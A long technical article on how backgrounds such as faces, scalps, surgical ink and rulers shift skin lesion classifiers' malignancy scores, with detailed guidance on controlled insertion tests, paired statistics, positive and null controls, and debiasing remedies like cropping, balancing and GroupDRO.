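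Adding a face also changes the image's scale and colours. A close-up might show 5 centimetres of skin, while a picture of a whole face shows about 25, so each patch of skin takes up far fewer pixels. Eyes, lips and hair add colours and edges that plain skin lacks. The model may respond to any of these changes, or to the picture looking more like a portrait than a medical photograph. If a picture of a hand taken from the same distance lowered the score just as much, the face itself would not be the cause.

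The outcome measure is also limited, because the researchers did not compare the score for "malignant" with the score for "benign". With a face in view, "this lesion is" could continue with "on the cheek", which would make "malignant" less likely without favouring "benign" over it. Sixteen examples that all end in one of two words should make other continuations unlikely, so this is probably a smaller problem than the missing lesions. It is also easy to fix, since the model already computes the probability of "benign". VCR doesn't resolve the uncertainty because it uses the same outcome measure.

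The effect may also come from the sixteen examples in the prompt. Some DDI images show parts of faces and necks. If even one example showed part of a face, it was probably labelled "benign", since three quarters of the examples were, and the model could have learned from it that faces go with benign lesions. *BiasICL* found this kind of learning for skin type, and a face is at least as easy to recognise.

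Other models can also pick up patterns from examples. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six models outside medicine. Examples showing one gender pushed the models' captions and pronouns towards that gender, but did not have this effect on their answers to questions about an image.

A run without examples would show whether OpenFlamingo-4B learned the association in training. Janizek and colleagues describe such runs only for the ink dots. A run with different examples would show how much the result depends on the sixteen they used.

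Even with these gaps, the experiments show that OpenFlamingo-4B's output changes with the scene around the skin. The researchers predicted the direction of the change for faces and scalps before making the test images, and were right both times. If the output depended only on the lesion, the two sets of images would have had the same average score.

They did not test faces or scalps on dark skin. In the other model, solved examples seemed to change the effect of ink differently for light and dark skin, so a result for light skin may not hold for dark skin.

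### Comparison with where cancers occur

Skin cancer is common on faces and scalps, so a lower score there seems to be in the wrong direction. In *Anatomical Locations of Keratinocyte Carcinomas Among United States Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*, Usovich, Meisenheimer and colleagues (2025) counted 31,663 basal and squamous cell carcinomas in patients at one American centre. The last column of this table divides the two cancers' combined share at each site by that site's share of the skin, so the whole-body average is 1.

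| Site | Share of skin | Share of basal cell carcinomas | Share of squamous cell carcinomas | Relative density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 2.4% | 47.9% | 35.0% | 17.6 |
| Scalp | 3.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% | 1.7 |
| Trunk | 30.0% | 19.7% | 9.0% | 0.5 |

Per square centimetre, facial skin had about 35 times as many of these cancers as the trunk, and the scalp had about three times as many as the trunk. The patients were almost all white men, with an average age of 73. Usovich and colleagues also note that doctors may biopsy the head and neck more readily because they consider it a high-risk area.

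The face also has many harmless lesions, so the correct adjustment to a score is far smaller than 35. The Queensland counts gave a factor of 1.80 for moving a lesion from the trunk to the face. *Skin Cancer Excision Analysis in a Single Rural Center in Scotland's Highlands* found 58.8% of the cancerous lesions on the head and neck, compared with 32.4% of the others. Combined with its figures for the trunk, this gives a factor of about 2.7, but with only 109 lesions the true value could be from about 1 to 7.

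Plain generated skin has no particular site, so a face should be compared with a lesion of unknown site rather than one on the trunk. By the Queensland counts, the factor for a face is then only 1.24, and a malignancy score of 0.25 should rise to 0.29. Neither source gives a good figure for the scalp alone.

The prompt asks about any malignant lesion, so the right standard is the small rise, although a fall could suit a detector of melanoma alone. But all of these factors describe patients with a lesion, and the generated images had none. The fall in the log-probability therefore only suggests that the model has learned the wrong association with faces, and a test on images with lesions would be needed to establish it.

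### Cancers on real faces

To show that a model misses cancers on faces, a tester needs lesions with known diagnoses, a fixed threshold and a count of the cancers that score below it. In *Skin lesions of face and scalp*, Haenssle, Winkler and colleagues (2021) ran this test on Moleanalyzer-Pro, a classifier approved as a medical device in the European Union. They gave it dermoscopic images of 100 lesions, nearly all diagnosed from tissue. Fifty-two were cancers or precancerous patches.

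The classifier missed two of the 52, a sensitivity of 96.2% (95% interval 87.0% to 98.9%). The 64 dermatologists in the study missed an average of 8.2, even though they also had a wider photograph, the patient's age and sex, and the lesion's location on the body. The classifier's AUC was 0.929, close to the 0.926 to 0.945 it reached on three larger collections not limited to the face and scalp. These results give no sign that cancers on the head were especially hard for it to classify, but only five of the 100 lesions were on the scalp.

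This result neither contradicts nor confirms the one for OpenFlamingo-4B, because Moleanalyzer-Pro is a different kind of model and was given different images. Its dermoscopic close-ups included facial skin around the lesion, but would not have shown a whole face, hair or a collar.

Haenssle and colleagues also tested the classifier on 240 face and scalp lesions from Queensland. Sensitivity was still 90.4%, but specificity fell from 68.8% on the first set to 48.4%, so the classifier wrongly flagged about half of the benign lesions. They suggest that severely sun-damaged skin next to many of these lesions could be the reason. If so, the background raised the scores, which is the opposite of what Janizek and colleagues found for faces.

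Clinical photographs are closer to the OpenFlamingo experiment. *A deep-learning algorithm to classify skin lesions from mpox virus infection* reports results by body region for a network that recognises mpox from photographs. The network's sensitivity was lowest on the head, at 78.9%, and was 100% in images so close up that the body region was not recognisable.

We would expect that pattern if a visible face lowered the score, but there are other explanations. Lesions appear smaller in pictures taken from further away, and mpox may look different on the face. Sensitivity was also only 80.5% on the arms and hands, so the head was hardly an exception. Cropping the same photographs closely around the lesion would remove the face without changing the disease, though the lesion would also fill more of the image.

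### Newer and medical models

The original study tested faces and scalps on only one small model, and ink dots on a different one. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the face and scalp test on a newer, larger or specifically medical multimodal model, so it is unknown whether the models that patients and doctors now use give lower scores to lesions on faces.

Medical training alone does not guarantee that a model will resist such effects. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) compared two general models, LLaVA and Gemma, with their medical versions, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. On 50 melanomas and 50 harmless moles, most of the models performed close to chance. They were also sensitive to wording. For example, MedGemma's share of correct answers on a pneumonia task rose from 56% to 75% when the researchers swapped the order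 of the two answer options. The researchers did not vary the background, but their results suggest that anyone who adds faces to images for these models should try several wordings, because an effect found with one may disappear or reverse with another.

The closest test of current commercial models removes the lesion instead of adding a background. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) asked nine models whether a particular finding, such as a polyp, was present in scans, X-rays and colonoscopy images. They used no photographs of skin. The models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images with a lesion. After a program painted over the lesion, the models still reported it in 41% to 62% of the images.

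None of the models reported a finding on a blank grey image, so the question alone doesn't explain these answers. They must have depended on something still in the picture, which could be the surroundings or traces of the lesion that the program left behind. To check for traces, medical specialists looked at 36 of the altered images. They accepted the erasure in 20, and on those the models still reported the finding 43% of the time. The 95% interval is wide, from 32% to 56%, because there were so few images.

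On a separate set of images, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still reported between 32% and 42% of the lesions that had been erased. So models much more capable than OpenFlamingo-4B can also give answers that the lesion itself doesn't support. Gurram and colleagues' results don't show whether a face or a scalp would make these models more or less likely to call a lesion malignant.

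## Controls and statistics for a background test

The generated faces and scalps that Janizek and colleagues showed to OpenFlamingo-4B apparently had no lesions. A more convincing insertion test takes real lesions with known diagnoses and puts each one on several backgrounds. The tester also has to measure how much the score changes when an edit alters nothing of interest, because cutting, pasting and relighting can all affect the score.

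### Surgical ink: the same lesions with and without a cue

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma classifier on the same lesions with and without surgical ink. The classifier was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three images of each of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas: one of unmarked skin, one with violet surgical pen marks, and one cropped by hand to remove the marks. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), which reuses the images, reports that some of the marks were drawn on the skin before a second photograph and others were added electronically.

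| Image | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | False alarms among 107 moles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 |
| Cropped to remove the marks | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 |

Each lesion serves as its own comparison, so differences between patients can't explain the 41 extra false alarms. For yes-or-no answers like these, the statistics depend only on the lesions whose answer changed. If b moles became false alarms when marked and c stopped being false alarms, McNemar's test calculates

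z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The published totals give b − c = 41, but not b and c separately. Even the least favourable combination, b = 58 and c = 17, gives z = 4.7, well above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

A test on melanomas alone would have made the ink look helpful, since with ink the network detected the one melanoma it had missed on unmarked skin. But scores for the moles rose too, which shows that the ink raised scores in general. The AUC fell only slightly, so most of the harm came from higher scores pushing benign lesions over the threshold.

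The cropped images are harder to interpret. If cropping had only undone the effect of the ink, specificity would have returned to about 84%. It rose to 97%, so the crop itself must have changed the scores, perhaps by making the lesion larger in the frame. Scoring cropped copies of the unmarked images would have measured that effect. A second unmarked photograph of each lesion would also have been useful, because two photographs differ a little in angle and light even without ink.

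### Making the images

Doctors can draw on a patient's skin, but nobody can move a mole from a back to a face. The tester has to cut the lesion out of its photograph, with a narrow margin of its own skin, and paste it into other pictures. It should have the same size, position and orientation in each. Four comparisons then separate the effect of a face from the effects of the editing:

| Image | Compare with | What the difference measures |
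|---|---|---|
| Lesion pasted back onto its own skin | Untouched photograph | Cutting and pasting |
| Lesion on another person's plain skin | Lesion pasted back onto its own skin | Any change of skin |
| Lesion on a hand | Lesion on another person's plain skin | A recognisable body part |
| Lesion on a face | Lesion on a hand | The face in particular |

The two versions on plain skin are sham edits. They are cut, blended and resized in the same way as the face version, so a visible join would affect them too. Part of the difference between face and hand may be legitimate, so the tester should compare it with the shift expected from local counts.

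Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used a similar subtraction to measure how much models depend on the scene around an object. They erased an object from photographs, left the things that usually appear with it, and asked models whether the object was there. They took the error rate on this question and subtracted the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. On two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. A shift of that size could account for all of a small effect, though it hardly matters for a large one.

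#### Scale, colour and skin tone

All the backgrounds in a test should cover the same width of skin, so that a mole appears the same size in each. A whole face, for example, should be compared with a back photographed from the same distance. At 224 by 224 pixels, a 6-millimetre mole would be about 5 pixels wide in a picture showing 25 centimetres of face, which is too small to assess. In a picture showing 6 centimetres of cheek, with the corner of the mouth in view, the same mole would be 22 pixels wide.

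Colour can have a larger effect than the cue under test. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of dermoscopic images that differed only in their overall colour setting. The colour difference changed the log-odds of melanoma by an average of 0.84 to 2.49, depending on the classifier, and darker images scored higher. A slightly warmer lamp in the face photographs could therefore hide a 0.3 drop in log-odds caused by the face, or produce a similar drop by itself. The tester should match the brightness and tint of the skin next to the lesion across all versions, then test a copy of the plain-skin version with the remaining colour difference added.

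The test should also control for skin tone. Each lesion should go onto faces and plain skin that match the tone it came from, since putting it on a different tone is a separate experiment. There should be enough lesions from light and dark skin to report results for each group separately.

A background swap by Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, shows why these precautions matter. They trained skin lesion classifiers on images from many ISIC sources. The classifiers were least accurate on images from the Royal Prince Alfred Hospital, which have white backgrounds instead of the black used by other sources. They replaced the white with black in 16 of these images and measured the entropy of the predictions, which is highest when a model gives benign and malignant equal probability.

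| Method | Original entropy | Change with black background | Change with black background and markers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensembles | 0.504 | −0.074 | −0.114 |
| MC Dropout | 0.224 | −0.066 | −0.097 |
| DropConnect | 0.283 | −0.219 | −0.158 |
| Flipout | 0.590 | −0.119 | −0.135 |
| DUQ | 0.408 | −0.092 | −0.174 |

All five methods became more certain after the edit. But they share a network design and were tested on the same 16 images, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than five separate experiments. Koole and colleagues caution that the edit also changed the lighting and contrast around the lesion. They don't report changes in accuracy, because a single changed answer would shift it by 6.3 percentage points.

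A change in entropy also can't show whether a white background makes cancer seem more or less likely, because scores of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same entropy. Log-odds would show the direction. Making the opposite swap, from black to white, on images from other hospitals would help separate the effect of the background from that of anything else unusual about these 16 pictures.

#### Edits made by a generator

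A diffusion model can make more natural edits than cutting and pasting. Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, used such a model to add one kind of artifact at a time to an image, which gave them controlled pairs to compare. Across three dermoscopic collections (ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2), classifiers were most sensitive to ink, rulers and patches. They also found that networks trained on whole images did better than those trained on only the lesion or only the background.

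When a generator adds a ruler to a picture, it may also change fine texture throughout the picture. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect doctored photographs, accounts for this with a separate control for each kind of edit. For diffusion edits, the control is the original image after the generator has compressed and rebuilt it, with the original subject then restored. For pasted backgrounds, the control is the subject pasted onto a resized copy of its own photograph. Both controls would work for skin images, with the lesion as the subject.

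Simulation can avoid the problem for simple artifacts. *OASIS* (2026) describes an open-source simulator that makes pairs of synthetic skin images with and without a ruler, a dark frame, hair, blood vessels or a colour chart. It doesn't include faces or scalps, and a model may respond differently to synthetic skin than to real skin.

#### Discarding failed edits

Some edits will fail, for instance because the lesion ends up across a nostril. *Inference Dynamics* excludes pairs with obvious editing traces or unintended changes elsewhere in the picture. Somebody who has not seen the scores should decide which edits to exclude. If one version of a lesion is excluded, all its other versions should be too, so that every background has the same lesions.

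The same study keeps only the pairs in which removing the cue lowers the model's support for its answer by a set amount. This selection suits a study that traces a cue already known to matter through a network's layers, but it would guarantee a positive result in a test of whether faces matter at all.

### From scores to an effect

For each lesion i, the tester calculates

dᵢ = log-odds on the face − log-odds on plain skin

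For a large multimodal model, the log-odds are the log-probability of "malignant" minus the log-probability of "benign". The average of dᵢ is the effect of the face, and the tester should calculate it separately for malignant and benign lesions. Half the sum of the two averages is the shift, and the malignant average minus the benign one is the change in separation. Two invented models show the difference:

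| | Malignant average | Benign average | Shift | Change in separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model treats a face as a benign sign | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| The face distracts the model from the lesion | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |

A clinic could correct the first model by adding 0.5 to the log-odds of every lesion on a face. Adding a constant would not help the second model, because it has lost information about the lesion.

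Pairing also reduces the number of lesions needed. Suppose log-odds vary between lesions with a standard deviation of 2.0, while the effect of a face has a standard deviation of 0.6. With 50 lesions on faces and 50 different ones on plain skin, the standard error of the average difference is 2.0 × √(2/50) = 0.40. With the same 50 lesions on both backgrounds, it is 0.6/√50 = 0.085. The unpaired design would need about 22 times as many lesions per group to be equally precise.

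The paired test needs about 32 lesions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.3. A tester who wants separate results for malignant and benign lesions needs about 32 of each. The tester should also report how many lesions cross the referral threshold in each direction, because those patients' care would change.

### Counting independent images

Rotated or cropped versions of one image tend to give similar results, so they can't count as separate images. With n images, m versions of each and a correlation of ρ between versions of the same image, the equivalent number of independent images is

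nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a tester has eight lesions and makes ten versions of each, always rotating the face image and the plain one in the same way. This gives 80 differences in log-odds, with an average of −0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The correlation is 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance lies between lesions and 20% between versions of the same lesion. The 80 differences are then worth

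80 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 80 / 8.2 = 9.8

or about 10 independent images.

| | Counting 80 values | Allowing for the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.60/√80 = 0.067 | 0.60/√9.8 = 0.192 |
| 95% interval | −0.43 to −0.17 | −0.75 to +0.15 |
| p-value | about 0.00003 | about 0.16 |

The second interval is wider for another reason. With only eight lesions, the estimate of the standard deviation is uncertain, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36 instead of the usual value of about 1.96.

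The first column seems to prove that the face lowers the score. The second is compatible with no effect, but also with a drop large enough to change a decision. For example, a lesion that scores 0.55 on plain skin could score anywhere from 0.37 to 0.59 on a face. It would therefore be wrong to conclude either that the model responds to faces or that it ignores them.

A tester can get the same standard error of 0.192 without the formula by averaging the ten differences for each lesion and running an ordinary paired test on the eight averages. The formula is still useful for planning. Even with thousands of versions per lesion, eight lesions can't give more precision than 8/0.8 = 10 independent images. Matching the precision of 80 independent images would take 66 lesions with ten versions each, or 80 lesions with one version each. Finding more lesions is nearly always a better use of effort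 than making more versions.

The test also needs several faces. If every lesion goes onto the same face, the result applies only to that face, and its expression or lighting may be responsible. Suppose the effect varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 between lesions and 0.3 between faces, and the tester puts each of 100 lesions on four faces. The standard error is then roughly √(0.6²/100 + 0.3²/4) = 0.16. Doubling the number of faces would lower it to 0.12, while doubling the number of lesions would barely change it. Lesions from the same patient should also be grouped in the analysis, for the same reason as versions of the same image.

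Large test sets create the opposite problem. Koole and colleagues had 5,920 test images, and every difference between groups they tested was significant at p < 0.001, so they judged the differences by their size. A background test on a set that large would very probably give a significant result for any visible change, including the sham edits.

### Positive controls

If a test shows no effect from faces, it may be too weak to detect one. To rule this out, the tester can run it on a positive control, a model known to use faces.

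According to Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023), Nauta and colleagues made a model of this kind by training a skin cancer classifier on data in which only benign images had coloured patches. When they inserted patches into malignant images, misdiagnoses increased significantly, as expected of a classifier that has learned to associate patches with benign lesions. For faces, the tester could train a network on data in which only benign lesions appear on faces. Repeating this with weaker links, such as 80% and then 60% of the facial lesions benign, would show how strong the dependence must be for the test to detect it.

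#### A control that learned the wrong feature

Rahman and colleagues found in November 2026 that a positive control can also be misleading. They studied features inside the lesion, but the same problem would apply to a background cue.

The audit used a diffusion model that generates dermoscopic images from seven settings, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma. It raised one setting from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the starting noise the same, and measured the change in a classifier's log-odds of melanoma. It did this starting from typical melanomas and typical benign lesions, each in a realistic and an exaggerated form. Only four features responded most to their own setting: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression (areas where the lesion has faded or scarred).

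To check the audit, the researchers trained one classifier to detect pigmentation and another to detect a bluish-white veil. For each, the positive examples were the quarter of the images with the most of that feature, and the negative examples were the quarter with the least. Before running the audit, the researchers wrote a rule for passing the check into their code. For each classifier, the feature it was trained to detect had to have the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of the four starting points. A classifier trained on shuffled melanoma labels also had to show little response.

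The pigmentation classifier passed from all four starting points, but the veil classifier failed every time, so the audit was invalid under its own rule.

The main fault was in the control. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil label of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, so most images in the "most veiled" quarter had hardly any veil. That quarter differed from the rest much more in blood vessels and pigment network than in veil, and the classifier learned those features instead. In the audit, raising the vessel setting changed the log-odds by 4.9, while raising the veil setting changed them by 1.2.

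A control for faces could go wrong in the same way. If the training images with faces also show older patients, the control may learn to recognise wrinkles instead of faces. Inserting young faces would then have no effect, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the test had failed.

#### Matched controls

Rahman and colleagues then built better controls for the four features that their generator could change reliably. They paired images that had the same melanoma label and differed strongly in one feature but were nearly equal in the other six. They trained four classifiers for each feature, 16 in all.

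The audit was compared with an older method related to VCR, concept activation vectors, which finds a direction in a network's activations that separates images with a concept from random images. The method then counts how often moving in that direction would raise the network's score.

| Method | Matched controls whose target it recovered |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 |
| Concept activation vectors | 11 of 16 |
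| Regression of the score on measured features | 16 of 16 |

The sixteen successes are weaker evidence than sixteen independent ones would be, because the four classifiers for each feature learned from the same image pairs. Rahman and colleagues count the four as one validated concept. They also chose this design after their first one failed, although they set the pass rule before running the new one.

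The test was also partly circular, because the same program had supplied the labels for both the generator and the controls. When a second program labelled new controls, the audit recovered the target in 12 of 12 cases for three of the features. The researchers could not test regression structures, which yielded only 37 training pairs, below the minimum of 50.

Concept activation vectors did worse partly because of the layers the researchers applied them to. In the last layers of two of the network types, the gradient is the same for every image, so each run can only give a score of 0 or 1. VCR wouldn't necessarily do as badly, since it uses the size of the effect and not just its sign. Still, the result shows that a tester can't assume such a method works without trying it on controls.

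Plain regression goes wrong when features occur together. Matching removes this overlap, so matched controls can't test for that failure, even though regression got a perfect result on them. On the real melanoma classifiers, regression ranked blood vessels first, while the audit found a large effect for pigmentation and almost none for vessels. The vessel setting also changed other features, which partly cancelled its effect. Inserting a face can hide an effect in the same way if the face lowers the score while the darker lighting around it raises the score.

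### Null classifiers

A null classifier learns from the same images as a real one, but with the labels shuffled, so it can't learn what melanoma looks like. Its responses to an edit show how large an effect the test measures when the training labels carry no information about the images.

The single null classifier in the first rule appeared to pass easily because its output hardly varied from image to image. Its log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.12 on real images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. Its largest response was 2% of the melanoma classifiers' typical largest response, but 47% after each classifier's effects were divided by its own standard deviation.

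The researchers then trained 17 more null classifiers, for a total of 18. Across these, 13% of the effects were positive and significant in the statistical test. If the networks had no consistent responses, a two-sided test at the 5% level would give about 2.5% in that direction. Under the ranking rule, four of the 18 would also have passed as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

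These responses may not have been measurement errors. The test treated each generated image as an independent unit, so it could only show that one network responds consistently to a change. Even a network trained on meaningless labels turns pixels into a score, and it may consistently score darker images higher. To attribute such a response to what networks learn from melanoma labels, the researchers had to compare several networks, treating each network as the independent unit.

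A measure they added after seeing the results did better:

margin = (effect of the target feature − largest effect of any other feature) / standard deviation of the classifier's log-odds on real images

The test distinguished all eight pigment network controls, all eight blood vessel controls and seven of the eight pigmentation controls from every null classifier. It failed for regression structures, whose controls had margins near zero.

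The main result for melanoma, the effect of pigmentation, only narrowly exceeded the null range. Raising pigmentation increased the log-odds in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 images, by 3.12 on average, and in all six trained on HAM10000. In standardised units, the average effect for the six main classifiers was 1.01, more than four times the null average of 0.23, but the null classifiers varied so much that their 95th percentile was 0.88. The effect of regression structures also exceeded the null range, but it appeared consistently in only one of the six HAM10000 classifiers.

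Networks of the same type, trained on the same data from different random starting points, also varied in their response to pigmentation, with a standard deviation of 0.73 in log-odds. An effect measured in one version of a model may therefore differ in size after the model is retrained.

#### What significance can support

A significant result in a well-controlled insertion test supports the claim that adding a face changes this model's score, even without null classifiers. If a clinic's model scores a melanoma lower when a face is in the image, the patient may miss a referral whether the model learned this from biased data or by accident.

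The stronger claim that the model learned from its training data to treat faces as a benign sign requires a comparison with null classifiers. A significant response to faces isn't enough, since networks trained on shuffled labels also gave significant responses.

Outsiders can't retrain a large commercial model on shuffled labels, but if the prompt contains solved examples, they can shuffle their labels and check whether a face still affects the model's answer. This shows whether the effect depends on the examples, but not how much of it comes from the original training.

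Testers can also compare the face with many unremarkable backgrounds, such as hands, knees, towels and walls, on the same lesions. If the face is no different from R such backgrounds, the chance that it lowers the score more than all of them is 1/(R + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.053 with 18 backgrounds, as with the 18 null classifiers, and 0.025 with 39.

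## Reducing background dependence and testing again

If a controlled test shows that a face lowers a model's malignancy score, the four main remedies, in rough order of effort, are cropping the image to the lesion, balancing the training data, replacing backgrounds during training, and penalising the network for encoding whether a face is present. Cropping can be applied to a finished model, while the other three require retraining. After any of them, the tester has to repeat the test, preferably on lesions that were not used to choose the remedy.

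### Why ordinary accuracy can't judge a remedy

A shortcut raises accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images, so a model that stops using it may score lower on them. Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *MaskMedPaint*, show how misleading such scores can be. They selected dermoscopic training images in which rulers appeared with melanoma, and tested networks on images with the same pattern and on a target set without it. The low accuracy on the target set suggests that this set mostly reversed the pattern.

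| Training images | Accuracy, same pattern | Accuracy, target set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.0% | 14.6% |
| Background blanked out | 67.1% | 38.5% |
| Originals plus copies with repainted backgrounds | 74.6% | 34.4% |
| A larger, more varied set, for reference | 62.8% | 74.2% |

Someone who judged by the first column would choose the network that was wrong on 85% of the target images over the reference network. Both remedies helped, but the networks still got more than 60% of them wrong.

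In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues introduced a similar test for skin lesions, called a trap set. They divide a collection so that artifacts predict the diagnosis in one direction in the training images and in the opposite direction in the test images. A network that relies on the artifacts does badly on the test images. *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) added a setting from 0 (a random split) to 1 (the strongest trap). At 1, the correlation between rulers and malignancy was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing, and for hair it was −0.28 and 0.30. The correlations for gel bubbles and patches didn't change sign, so these trap sets are a weak test of whether a network relies on them.

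The 2020 study used trap sets to compare two remedies. One replaced the background with the average training image. The other penalised the network for encoding any of the seven artifacts. These are the AUCs for the one network design that the researchers used in all three versions:

| Version | Trap set | Interactive Atlas, dermoscopic | Interactive Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
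| Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 | not reported |
| Penalty | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

Bissoto and colleagues concluded that debiasing methods were not ready for skin lesion models. On the trap set, the penalty only raised the network's performance to about chance. The study's largest improvement on clinical photographs, from 0.634 to 0.701, was between two different network designs, so the penalty may not explain all of it.

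A network with random outputs does equally well on a trap set whichever class the artifacts are associated with, so the tester needs to look at the AUC itself as well as how much it falls. The threshold is also worth checking again, because a remedy can shift every score.

### Cropping to the lesion

Much of the improvement in results by 2022 came from the simplest step, changing the test images. Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on ordinary images but tested them on images altered with a procedure they call NoiseCrop. It outlines the lesion, fills the background with random coloured pixels, then crops and enlarges the image so that the lesion fills the frame. On the strongest trap set, this raised an ordinary network's AUC from 0.58 to over 0.72 without retraining. The network had evidently learned useful features of the lesion, but the artifacts had influenced its predictions more.

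NoiseCrop needs an outline of every lesion, drawn by a person or by another network. It lowered performance on trap sets with weaker artifact patterns and on three of four outside collections. The exception was PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs.

One explanation is that the networks had never seen a background of random pixels. Bissoto and colleagues think this unlikely because NoiseCrop worked well on the trap sets. They suspect the networks lost other shortcuts that had inflated their scores. But on a strong trap set, removing misleading artifacts helps so much that it could hide any harm from the noise. A plain crop with a narrow margin of real skin avoids the problem because it adds no random pixels.

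According to *Skin Deep Unlearning*, the surgical ink study recommended that an experienced dermatologist do any manual cropping, to avoid cutting off important information.

### Stating the body site separately

Cropping out a face also removes information about the body site, which is legitimate evidence. A clinic can restore it by entering the site separately. Suppose a cropped lesion scores 0.40. With the Queensland likelihood ratios of 1.24 for the face and 0.69 for the trunk, the score becomes 0.45 for a lesion on the face and 0.32 for one on the trunk. Anyone can check this adjustment, and the clinic can change it when it has better local counts.

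If the network can still recognise the site from the remaining skin, as networks often can, the adjustment would count the site twice. To check, the clinic can compare the average adjusted score at each site with the share of lesions there that turned out to be malignant. If facial lesions have an average score of 0.45 but only 35% are malignant, the adjustment is too large.

A large multimodal model can take the body site as text in its prompt, but extra information doesn't always help. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) tested three low- to mid-priced models on photographs of 78 skin complaints, most of them unrelated to cancer. They ran each model with the photographs alone, then added the body site and the patient's age, sex, skin type, symptoms and other details. The table shows how often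 a model's list of diagnoses included at least one given by either of two dermatologists.

| Model | Photographs only | With patient details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.1% | 53.0% |

On the study's three other measures of agreement, Claude and GPT-4o-mini improved and Gemini got worse. With 78 cases, a change of four percentage points is only about three cases. Dolphin and Knowles added all the details at once and didn't crop the photographs, so their results don't isolate the effect of stating the site. A clinic that wants to state the site should test its own model on cropped images, with and without that one sentence.

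### Balancing the training data

Balancing makes a cue equally common in malignant and benign training images, so that it no longer predicts the diagnosis. In the invented set, hair appears in 20 of 100 malignant images and 60 of 100 benign ones. Discarding 50 of the hairy benign images would leave hair in 10 of the remaining 50, matching the 20% in the malignant group, but would also remove a quarter of the data. Giving rare combinations more weight during training keeps every image, but a few pictures, such as the 20 hairy malignant ones, then strongly influence what the network learns.

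Balancing the data does not necessarily reduce overall performance. Brown and colleagues removed chest X-rays until patients with and without fluid around the lungs had similar ages. The AUC was then 0.883, compared with 0.882 on the original data.

With many cues, there are too many combinations to balance by discarding images. Bissoto and colleagues used a training method called GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the largest error:

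minimise the maximum, over all groups g, of (average error in group g)

Suppose a network has an average error of 0.1 on hairless melanomas and 0.9 on hairy ones, and 5% of melanomas are hairy. Ordinary training minimizes the overall average, which is only 0.14, so it would change the network little. GroupDRO would try to reduce the error of the worst group, which is the 0.9 on hairy melanomas.

The researchers made a group for every combination of the seven artifacts and the diagnosis that occurred in the training data, which gave more than 90 groups. They used networks trained on the 2018 ISIC annotations to label the artifacts in the larger 2019 set, so they didn't have to label every image by hand. GroupDRO raised the AUC on the strongest trap set from 0.58 to 0.68, and to 0.74 when combined with NoiseCrop. When the data had little bias, GroupDRO did worse than ordinary training, as expected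 of a network that has lost some shortcuts.

Results on outside collections were mixed. GroupDRO alone helped on the PH2 collection at every level of training bias. On the Interactive Atlas, it helped with clinical photographs only when the bias was high, and it didn't help with dermoscopic images. The collections that gained most from debiasing had artifacts like those in the training images, such as dark corners in PH2, while the Atlas has a different style of ruler. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned to ignore particular artifacts without learning to rely more on medical features. A network trained on data balanced for hair may therefore still respond to faces, unless faces were labelled and balanced too.

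### Replacing backgrounds during training

A researcher can copy each training lesion onto new backgrounds, keeping its diagnosis, instead of discarding images. Jin and colleagues did this with a diffusion model that kept the lesion and repainted everything else in the style of the target images. It added rulers to 39.3% of the benign images and removed them from 46.9% of the malignant ones. The remedy only partly worked. One reason may be that the researchers also trained on the original images, in which rulers still predicted melanoma.

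In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) use a simpler program to repaint the skin around a lesion in different tones. They first trained an ordinary network on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000, then used its saliency maps to decide what to repaint.

1. **Check the maps for stability.** The researchers add noise too faint for a person to notice, three times per image, and measure how similar the new saliency maps are to the original one. Identical maps score 1, and an average below 0.7 counts as unstable. Of 3,000 training images, 744 (24.8%) were unstable. Those images stay in the training set, but each gets two repainted versions instead of one, with tones from the whole range.

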